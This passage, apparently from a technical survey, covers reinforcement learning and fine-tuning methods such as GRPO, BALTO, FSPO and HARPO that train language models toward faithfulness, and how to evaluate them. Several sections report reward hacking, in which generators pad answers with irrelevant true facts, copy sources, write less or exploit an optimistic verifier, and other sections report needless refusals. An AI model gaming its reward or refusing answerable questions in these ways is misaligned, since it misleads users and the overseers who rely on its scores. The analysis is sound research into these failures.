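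Replacing run-time sampling with fine-tuning makes most sense when the new sources resemble the training sources, the generator already gets most of them right at least some of the time, and an occasional error does little harm. A strong generator may improve too little to justify the effort, as with Llama 3.2 on XSum. Like run-time selection, fine-tuning is limited by the verifier's mistakes, because a generator trained on the outputs a verifier passes also learns the errors the verifier missed.

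The main drawback of fine-tuning compared with run-time selection is that no verifier checks each new output. Run-time selection can reject a bad sample for a given source or decline to answer. The best FactTune model still made 2.76 false claims per biography, and nothing in its output marked them. A better verifier also improves run-time selection immediately, while a fine-tuned generator has to be trained again to benefit.

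Distillation may also keep only part of the benefit of selection, as it did for Wan and colleagues. Developers can combine the two by running a verifier on the trained generator's outputs, as Pitwall does. Extra candidates will probably help less than they did before training, though, because training makes the generator's samples more alike, so the verifier has less to choose from.

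## Reinforcement learning with a faithfulness reward

Preference training usually uses outputs the generator wrote before training began. As training changes the generator, those outputs become less like what it writes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new outputs throughout training, scoring them with a verifier and adjusting the generator after each batch. It needs only sources and a reward, with no reference texts or preference pairs. But the generator can learn to raise the reward without becoming more faithful.

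### How GRPO works

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also trained several of the verifiers described earlier. Each training step has four parts:

1. The generator writes a group of outputs for the same source, usually four or eight.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward r.
3. The program turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each one with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)
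4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

In the last part, training tries to maximise this quantity for each token:

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A )

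Here w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator produced it, and the clip function keeps w between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. With ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective after a 28% increase, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it after a 20% decrease. Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

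A negative advantage lowers a token's logit with a strength proportional to 1 − p, as gradient ascent does. This is less dangerous in reinforcement learning because training penalises only tokens that the generator has written. A token whose probability has dropped to 0.01 appears in only about one sample in a hundred, so training rarely penalises it further.

### The credit problem

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, even if only a few words are wrong. Suppose one generator had written all four summaries of Pam's chat. The table shows each summary's advantage under two rewards, one that requires the whole summary to be supported and one that measures the share of its claims that are supported.

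| Summary | Reward if fully supported | Advantage | Share of claims supported | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0.83 | +0.15 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |
| C | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.33 | −1.68 |

Under the first reward, training lowers the probability of everything in summary A, including its five correct claims. Under the second, summary D is bad enough to put summary A slightly above average, so training makes the false claim that Robert provided the address more likely.

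In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer financial questions from supplied documents, with eight answers per question. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one answer with a hallucination. At the average rate, a 300-token answer has about eight hallucinated tokens, and a penalty on the whole answer also penalizes the other 292.

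With a yes-or-no reward, a group of eight bad answers teaches the generator nothing, and the advantages in other groups depend on how many answers are clean. If a share p of the group is clean, they are

clean: √((1 − p)/p)    not clean: −√(p/(1 − p))

If one answer in eight is clean, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are clean, the bad one gets −2.65 on every token. The *BALTO* paper argues that this penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65.

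### Balanced advantages

BALTO assigns advantages to individual tokens instead. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model lists the claims in each answer, checks them against the source and picks out the shortest wrong passage in each false claim. If an answer states that revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024 and only the percentage is wrong, BALTO penalises only "11.4%".

Each unsupported token gets an advantage of −1. Tokens in supported claims share a positive advantage that exactly offsets the penalties. If there are N⁻ unsupported and N⁺ supported tokens, and each supported token gets a, then

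aN⁺ − N⁻ = 0, so a = N⁻ / N⁺

In an answer with 4 unsupported and 80 supported tokens, each unsupported token gets −1 and each supported token gets 4/80 = +0.05, so the total is −4 + 4 = 0. All other tokens get 0, including connecting words and the correct part of a false claim.

The balance is meant to stop the generator from earning more reward by changing the length of its answers. With penalties alone, it could earn more by making fewer claims. With a fixed +1 for every supported token, the answer in the example would total +76, and 20 more supported tokens would raise that to +96. Under BALTO, the total stays at zero, and the 20 extra tokens lower the reward for each supported token from 0.05 to 0.04.

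If an answer has no unsupported tokens, BALTO gives every token an advantage of zero, so the generator learns nothing from that answer, whether it is thorough or nearly empty. Training therefore doesn't reward adding safe claims. BALTO also avoids some of the pressure to leave things out, but it doesn't reward coverage.

The positive advantage is small only if most of the factual tokens are supported. With 20 unsupported tokens and 5 supported ones, each supported token would get an advantage of +4. That could matter for weak generators like the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose flagged chat summaries were 43% unsupported.

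Li, Guo and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if

4 × E[(N⁻)²] < T

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and E is the average over answers. If exactly 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were unsupported, this condition would hold only for answers shorter than about 326 tokens. BALTO could still have steadier updates on longer answers, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. In training, the average size of its updates, measured by the gradient, was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the other methods.

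### BALTO's results

The main tests use three measures. Faithfulness is the share of answers with no hallucinated claims. Informativeness is the share that make at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The Q-Score is the product of the two. These are the percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Training | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | RAGTruth, Q-Score | Finance, faithful | Finance, informative | Finance, Q-Score |
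|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 100 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 100 | 34.6 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 41.4 | 60.2 | 24.9 |
| GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 89.8 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness and Q-Score of the trained models. But GRPO with the share-of-claims reward achieved most of the improvement on both datasets. Its Q-Score on RAGTruth was only 2.1 points below BALTO's, and the paper gives no margins of error.

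The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did less well. On RAGTruth, BALTO raised its faithfulness from 62.2% to 94.0% but lowered its Q-Score from 62.2 to 53.3. On the financial questions, its Q-Score fell from 57.1 to 37.3.

The paper doesn't report answer length, but informativeness gives some indication of it. After BALTO training, 42% of the larger model's financial answers and 58% of the smaller model's made fewer claims than before. With the yes-or-no reward, 61% of the larger model's financial answers made fewer claims, so BALTO limited the loss of content but didn't prevent it.

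An answer with fewer claims can be just as useful. If the untrained model makes 20 claims, two of them false, and the trained model keeps only the 18 true ones, the new answer counts as uninformative. The measure can also overrate an answer, because replacing important facts with trivial ones doesn't lower the score.

The same model supplied BALTO's training signal and judged faithfulness, so other measures are a useful check. On questions whose sources deliberately contradict common knowledge, training raised the larger model's accuracy from 70.6% to 80.2%, based on a rule-based comparison with the expected answers. The smaller model improved only from 36.8% to 38.6%. On another set of questions answered from documents, word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) rose from 23.6 to 28.4.

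### What the balance contributes

Li, Guo and colleagues also changed the advantage of supported tokens while keeping the penalties the same. The results are for the larger model.

| Advantage of supported tokens | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | Finance, faithful | Finance, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| 0 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
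| 0.3 | 56.0 | 81.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

Penalties alone made the answers less informative, as expected, but also less faithful. Fixed rewards produced more claims and more errors. Oddly, a reward of 1 gave better faithfulness than 0.3, the opposite of what the argument about length would lead us to expect. Results may vary a lot between training runs.

Penalising whole claims instead of the shortest wrong passage lowered the Q-Score on the financial questions from 53.6 to 38.6. Marking the wrong passage adds only about 1% to the training time, because the verifier has already identified the error.

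Another test added mistakes to the labels. Ignoring 20% of the unsupported tokens lowered the Q-Score to 48.7, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as unsupported lowered it to 33.2. The paper concludes that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, but the second change affects far more tokens. In the example with 4 unsupported and 80 supported tokens, the first change would remove less than one penalty on average, while the second would add 16 false penalties to the 4 correct ones.

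False alarms are still a concern. When people checked 90 answers, they found that the verifier had caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated, so nearly one in five penalised claims was correct. Missed hallucinations can also do harm. If an answer contains both an unsupported claim that the verifier accepts and an error that it catches, BALTO raises the probability of the accepted claim along with the true ones.

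### FSPO and RLFH

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of Li and Ng's hallucination tests. They examined 200 questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

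FSPO uses a small verifier to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the output is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. FSPO then calculates the usual group advantage but reverses its sign for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. If an output has an advantage of −0.8, its supported sentences get +0.8 and its contradicted ones stay at −0.8.

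Summary A's advantage was +0.15 under the share-of-claims reward, so reversing the sign for its false claim would give that claim −0.15, which is the right direction. But the size of the penalty would still depend on how good the other summaries were. If every output in the group had the same reward, the advantage would be zero, and reversing its sign would change nothing.

FSPO also doesn't balance the push towards supported text with the push against unsupported text. In an output with 80 supported and 4 unsupported tokens, the total push towards supported text is 20 times larger. This may explain why FSPO kept more claims than BALTO on both datasets in the table but made many more errors. That comparison used a version of FSPO that Li, Guo and colleagues adapted to claims in answers.

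In Li and Ng's own tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, FSPO raised the share of truthful answers from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's accuracy at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The outputs were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, so FSPO didn't improve factuality by making them shorter. However, these tests measured answers from memory and the ability to recognise errors, not faithfulness to a source.

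RLFH, a 2025 method that uses PPO, splits an output into atomic facts, judges how true and informative they are, and turns those judgments into token-level rewards. Li, Guo and colleagues did not test the full method because its generator assesses its own outputs, which would have made the comparison unequal. Their experiment used fixed positive advantages to imitate one part of RLFH's design, so the results don't show how well RLFH works.

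### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. It is a greater risk in training than in re-scoring because training makes outputs that exploit the verifier more common. In the earlier example, 2% of candidates contained a kind of error that the verifier always scored above any clean text. If each round of training raised the odds of such errors by 20%, 44% of outputs would contain one after 20 rounds.

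Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a generator can also hack a factuality reward with true but unhelpful statements. In one of their early experiments, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The same can happen when the generator is summarizing a source. A summary of Pam's chat could report who wrote each message and that Pam thanked Robert, and every statement would pass the verifier.

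To prevent this, they combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims supported by evidence from a web search. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The terms measure factual precision, detail and relevance. Any answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

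They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions that the model answered from memory. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
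| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The second and third rows have the highest precision, and both have more correct claims than the untrained model. But the third row's answers won only 36.9% of the comparisons (last column), because the model had added general facts that had little to do with the question. Judged only by the other columns, this row would look best. Adding the relevance term to precision in the reward raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. When detail was weighted strongly, the model padded its answers again, even with the relevance term.

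Rewarding precision alone lowered the total number of claims from 45.6 to 40.1, although more of them were correct than before. The 1 in the reward's denominator may have limited the drop. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid division by zero, but it also raises the score of answers with more correct claims. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.50, while answers with 10 and 50 claims, all correct, score 0.91 and 0.98.

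A model trained with DPO instead of GRPO reached a similar precision of 67.8% but won only 37.8% of its comparisons, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. Much of this gap comes from the reward, because the DPO pairs were chosen for factual precision and similar length, not relevance. GRPO with the precision term alone won 43.5%.

Different models judged the answers in training and in the final tests, which makes it less likely that the gains reflect the preferences of one judge. However, no humans checked the answers. The method also needs a lot of computation. Running the claim checks in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, but the verifier still used 32 GPUs, compared with 40 for training.

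### All-or-nothing rewards and abstaining

Binary retrieval-augmented rewards, proposed in 2025, are stricter. A program retrieves evidence, checks the output against it, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no error and 0 otherwise, so a generator can't get partial reward by surrounding a false claim with many true ones.

But an all-or-nothing reward penalises long answers more heavily. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with 10 claims is fully correct 82% of the time and one with 30 claims 55% of the time, although the expected share of correct claims is 98% for both. The comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues, which used supplied documents, shows the same pattern. The smaller Qwen3 kept at least as many claims as before in 21.3% of its RAGTruth answers with the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 50.9% with the share-of-claims reward.

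A yes-or-no reward for correct answers also encourages guessing, because abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer. TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, therefore scores abstaining separately from correct and hallucinated answers. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 9. When the model is given source documents, it could abstain by writing that they don't contain the answer.

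### A checklist for coverage

KLCF measures coverage directly (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*). Before training, the model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia and turns the supported ones into a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, a verifier identifies which checklist facts each new answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out.

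If an answer states six of the ten facts on a checklist correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall reward is 6/10 = 0.60 and its precision reward is 6/7 = 0.86. A small model also rates the truth of every claim in the answer, including claims the checklist doesn't cover. The total reward combines these three scores with smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the truth score as the only factual reward raised its precision on questions based on Wikipedia articles from 43.5% to 72.4%, but lowered its recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. Using the checklist scores alone raised recall slightly, to 67.8%, but lowered precision to 42.4%. Giving half the weight to the truth score and a quarter to each checklist score raised precision to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%.

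The checklist also speeds up training because the program doesn't have to search for evidence each time. Calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a method that looked up each claim. Preparing the checklists and training the small model took 20 hours, which the faster reward calculation makes up for after about 78 steps.

In KLCF, the model answers questions from memory, and the checklist contains only facts that the model could already state. For summaries and answers from documents, a developer could instead make a checklist of the important facts in each source. The reward would then favor outputs that include those facts, which BALTO's reward doesn't do.

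### Faithfulness and writing quality in HARPO

Yu and colleagues built HARPO to make a generator more faithful without making it worse at other kinds of writing. Their verifier, HA-GRM, learned to mark unsupported spans and to compare the quality of two texts. It supplies both the faithfulness reward and the quality reward in HARPO.

The faithfulness reward is 1 if HA-GRM finds no unsupported spans. Otherwise it is minus the share of the text that those spans occupy. The writing reward comes from comparing the output with a reference answer, and it counts only if HA-GRM has found no unsupported spans:

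reward = faithfulness reward + writing reward (if the output has a clean verdict)

The usual alternative is to average the two rewards. Suppose the writing reward runs from 0 to 1, and a 200-character summary gets a writing reward of 1 but contains 31 unsupported characters. Its faithfulness reward is −0.155, so its average is 0.42. A summary with no unsupported characters and a writing reward of 0 averages 0.50, only slightly more. HARPO's rule gives the first summary −0.155 and the second 1, so good style can't make up for an unsupported claim.

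HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training. At the start, 95% of the examples are creative writing and the rest are summaries and questions about supplied texts. The share of creative writing falls to about 69% halfway through and 5% at the end.

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first two columns give the percentage of outputs with hallucinations, and the last two give scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model.

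| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training for faithfulness alone nearly eliminated the hallucinations that HA-GRM could find in summaries, but it roughly halved the scores for creative writing and general tasks. The outputs also quickly became shorter. Training for writing alone more than tripled the rate of hallucinations in summaries, and the outputs kept getting longer. HARPO's outputs got longer at first, then levelled off after about 60 steps.

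HARPO kept almost all of the improvement in faithfulness. The difference between 0.72% and 1.08% is only three of the 831 test summaries. The general score was slightly higher than before training, although a gain of 1.2 points on 500 prompts could easily be due to chance. Averaging the rewards gave a slightly lower hallucination rate on questions and a slightly higher score for creative writing, but it did worse on summaries and much worse on general tasks.

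These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from withholding the writing reward. With a fixed mix of tasks instead of the gradual change, 4.09% of the summaries had hallucinations, which is no better than averaging the rewards. When the order was reversed, so that training started with faithfulness and ended with creative writing, the rate was 9.64%, higher than before training. The order of the tasks therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rule for combining the rewards. The model trained only for faithfulness also saw no creative writing examples, so its lower scores may partly reflect the missing data.

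HARPO lowered both hallucination rates and raised both Arena-Hard scores on all five models Yu and colleagues tried, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the hallucination rate in summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56%, and the creative writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. Each experiment was run only once, but the consistency across models is encouraging.

HA-GRM both supplied the rewards and measured the hallucination rates, so the true rates are probably higher. It detected only 61% of the RAGTruth summaries that people had marked as containing hallucinations. If it misses an error in training, the output can still receive the full faithfulness reward and a writing reward.

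## Checking that the output is still useful

A generator can make fewer unsupported claims without getting better at using its source. It can write less, copy more of the source's wording or decline to answer, all of which raise the usual faithfulness scores. Coverage shows whether it is writing less, word overlap with the source shows whether it is copying more, and the answer rate, reported with accuracy on answered items, shows whether it is declining more often.

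### Writing less

Suppose a source contains ten important facts. One summary makes two claims, both correct. Another makes ten claims, of which nine are correct, and each of the nine states a different important fact.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 0.33 | 0.90 |

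The short summary scores better on precision, number of errors and any other measure of whether an output is free of unsupported claims. But a reader who relies on it misses eight of the ten facts. Coverage also depends on which facts a summary includes. If only five of the long summary's nine correct claims stated important facts, its coverage would be 0.50 and its F1 0.64.

F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, which is wrong for some uses. A false dose in a patient's summary can do more harm than several omissions, so it's better to report precision and coverage separately. Averaging over more measures can also hide a drop in one of them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model whose average quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Correctness, relevance and consistency improved, but the score for factual support fell by 0.43.

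Measuring coverage requires a list of the important facts, which open questions rarely have. VeriScore, a method for checking claims in long answers, instead divides an answer's number of correct claims by the median number of claims in answers to the same set of questions, so an answer can score above 1. Chen and colleagues rejected this measure and reported the raw number of correct claims. That number shows when answers have shrunk, but not whether the remaining claims are the important ones.

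### A test with a complete list of facts

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) takes its list of relevant facts from Formula 1 timing data. In each test case, a model must explain a race decision using only the data supplied. For a tyre strategy, the relevant facts are the number of stops, the laps they happened on, the tyre changes and the finishing position. A language model extracts the claims from each explanation, and a program compares them with the data. Because the program has the full list of relevant facts, it can calculate coverage exactly.

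Six large models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, wrote explanations for a sample of 207 cases in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Claims per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
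| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest precision and the lowest F1, but both margins are tiny. Its precision was 0.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, and with an average of 4.3 claims for each of 207 cases, chance alone could move it by about two points. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much clearer. It had the lowest precision and by far the highest coverage, so ranking the models by precision would put the most informative one last.

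The ranking also changes with the language. In English, Grok 4.3 made twice as many claims and had the best F1 of the six (0.858), although a content filter blocked about a third of its English cases. So one test like this can't show that a model is generally too brief.

Santillana also tested whether asking the models for more facts would be enough to raise coverage. In English, a prompt requesting every fact that the data supports improved coverage for only two of five models, and the average fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Grok 4.3 dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Such a large drop should be checked, particularly because the study had earlier counted failed calls to the claim extractor as zero coverage, which briefly reversed one of its rankings.

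The gap was smaller for weather forecasts, where each record contains only a few facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had a precision of 0.975 and a coverage of 0.503, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.947 and 0.667.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and it gives the test season as 2026 in one place and 2025 in others. No people judged the explanations, and the scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of another language model. The program ignores any claim outside its fixed list of types. One model said a driver's teammate was Verstappen and credited him with a swing in the title race. Neither claim was in the data, but the explanation still got a perfect score for precision.

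Several small models reached an F1 of about 0.98 after fine-tuning, far above any large model. Their training texts came from a program that filled templates with the same kinds of facts the test counts. As Santillana acknowledges, the models learned to reproduce the templates, so these scores may not carry over to freer writing.

### Copying the source

A summariser can also avoid errors by copying. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences move further from the wording of the source. Two measures show how much a summary copies. *Overlap* is the percentage of its words that come from the source, and *density* is the average length of the copied passages. (Many papers call the first measure coverage, but it doesn't show whether a summary includes the important facts.)

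In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested how much copying from the article improves faithfulness. They split the Gigaword training data into quarters by how much the reference headlines overlapped with their articles, then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter, with no other attempt to make it faithful. Three people judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. From the least copied quarter to the most, the models' headlines had overlaps of 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%, and 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2% of judgments, respectively, rated them faithful.

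These four points form a control curve. A new method has to beat the curve at the method's own level of overlap, because otherwise a developer could do as well by training on references that copy more from the source. The last column of the next table gives the curve's estimated height, using straight lines between the points.

| System | Overlap | Faithful | Control at the same overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
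| Standard training on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Masking words flagged by an error detector | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation and masking both improved on standard training, but they only matched a simple control trained on a quarter of the data. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but their figures don't quite support this. On the curve, loss truncation's 3.4-point rise in overlap accounts for only about 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain in faithfulness. Masking did beat the control on how-to articles from wikiHow.

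The selector, a form of re-scoring, takes one candidate from each of the four control models and returns the one that overlaps least with the source among those a fine-tuned FactCC accepts. Its headlines were about as faithful as those from standard training and copied much less. A similar selection that used human judgments instead of FactCC reached 98.0% faithfulness at almost the same overlap (63.6%). The candidates therefore usually included a faithful headline in fresh wording, but the verifier often failed to pick it.

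Automatic verifiers overstate the benefit of copying. Ladhak and colleagues found that three of them, including FactCC and an entailment model, gave higher scores when the output overlapped more with its source. A generator trained on such scores may learn to copy, though it doesn't always. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) tested training sets in which the faithful examples copied much more than the unfaithful ones. Faithfulness improved by 0.131, compared with an average of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing examples.

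Readers sometimes want copied text, such as the exact wording of a contract. Copying also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, summary A of Pam's chat uses words from the chat but gets the relation between them wrong.

### Declining to answer

Refusals can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on how a test counts them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist partly because most tests score a refusal no higher than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, as yes-or-no rewards do in training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives only partial credit.

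An open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. As with the penalties in TruthRL, answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above the target. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

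Other measures reward refusals too much. *CalibraRL* (2026) defines truthfulness as the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or declines, so a model that declines everything scores 100%. Calibration has a similar flaw, because a model that is never right is almost perfectly calibrated if it always reports a confidence near zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), one reward produced a calibration error of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero.

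How well a method appears to work depends heavily on the measure, as results from Altinisik and colleagues show. They compared VeriFY with two other ways of getting a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to refuse questions from TriviaQA. With self-consistency, the model refuses when its sampled answers disagree. Knowledge probing trains it to refuse questions it previously got wrong. The first four columns are percentages, and the last two are scores with the stated penalty subtracted for every wrong answer.

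| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 | 57.8 | 15.0 | −106.5 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 | 89.6 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 60.8 | 85.5 | 27.8 | 10.7 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 78.5 | 36.3 | −4.8 |

Self-consistency cut wrong answers by 96% and had the best accuracy on answered questions, but the model answered only one question in six. Self-consistency's truthfulness would be 98.3% by the definition in *CalibraRL*. VeriFY scores best when a wrong answer loses one point, and knowledge probing scores best when a wrong answer loses four. When a wrong answer loses nine points, all the methods score below zero, so a model that refused every question would score higher.

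Altinisik and colleagues also count needless refusals, which are questions that the original model answered correctly but the changed model declines to answer. These made up 40.6% of all questions for self-consistency and 8.3% for VeriFY. Both figures are slightly too high because some of the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that search documents and subtracts four points for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The systems aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they refuse by default. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the confidence target, because without one no imperfect model is best for every user. Training a model to follow stated targets is harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit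 Confidence Targets* (2026), training with a fixed penalty builds in a single level of risk tolerance, and an earlier attempt to train with several targets failed to produce different behaviour for each.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that now take refusals into account. It also finds that results for several methods that reward refusals in training, including TruthRL, are still reported as right or wrong.

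### When the same verifier trains and tests

The measures so far depend on correct verdicts on individual claims. If the verifier that judges the final outputs also trained the generator or selected its outputs, its mistakes affect both steps. For example, GPT-4o had both roles in Huang and colleagues' comparison of losses.

Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are bad and the verifier can detect half of them, so it reports 15%. Training removes four-fifths of the detectable errors and none of the others. The verifier now reports 3%, an improvement of 80%, but the true rate has only fallen from 30% to 18%, an improvement of 40%. If training also raises the rate of undetected errors from 15% to 30%, the verifier still reports 3%, but the true rate is 33%, which is worse than before training.

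*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a setting where a program can calculate the true score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules depend on ten features of the request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features decide each case.

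One of the imperfect verifiers used in training checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. By the end of training, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three decided the outcome. The explanations still had a normal word count, so a length check would have missed the problem. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

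One imperfect verifier, a language model used as the judge, gave about the same result as the exact score. In repeat experiments with other settings, training with the padding verifier always gave a lower true score than training with the exact score, but the size of the gap varied. The task is also much narrower than summarising a document.

A test before training can reveal this kind of weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known true scores, including padded and partial ones, and showed them to each verifier in pairs. The padding verifier preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs, and one that checked only the final decision did so in 50.4%, no better than chance. Someone with a summary verifier could test it the same way with a summary, a padded copy, a shortened copy and a copy with one error.

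Comparing the verifier's scores with human annotations also helps, but the comparison needs to include outputs from the trained generator, since training may have taught it to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses one Qwen model for both the training reward and the reported faithfulness score, and uses human annotations to check that model's reliability.

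### How much of the gain survives

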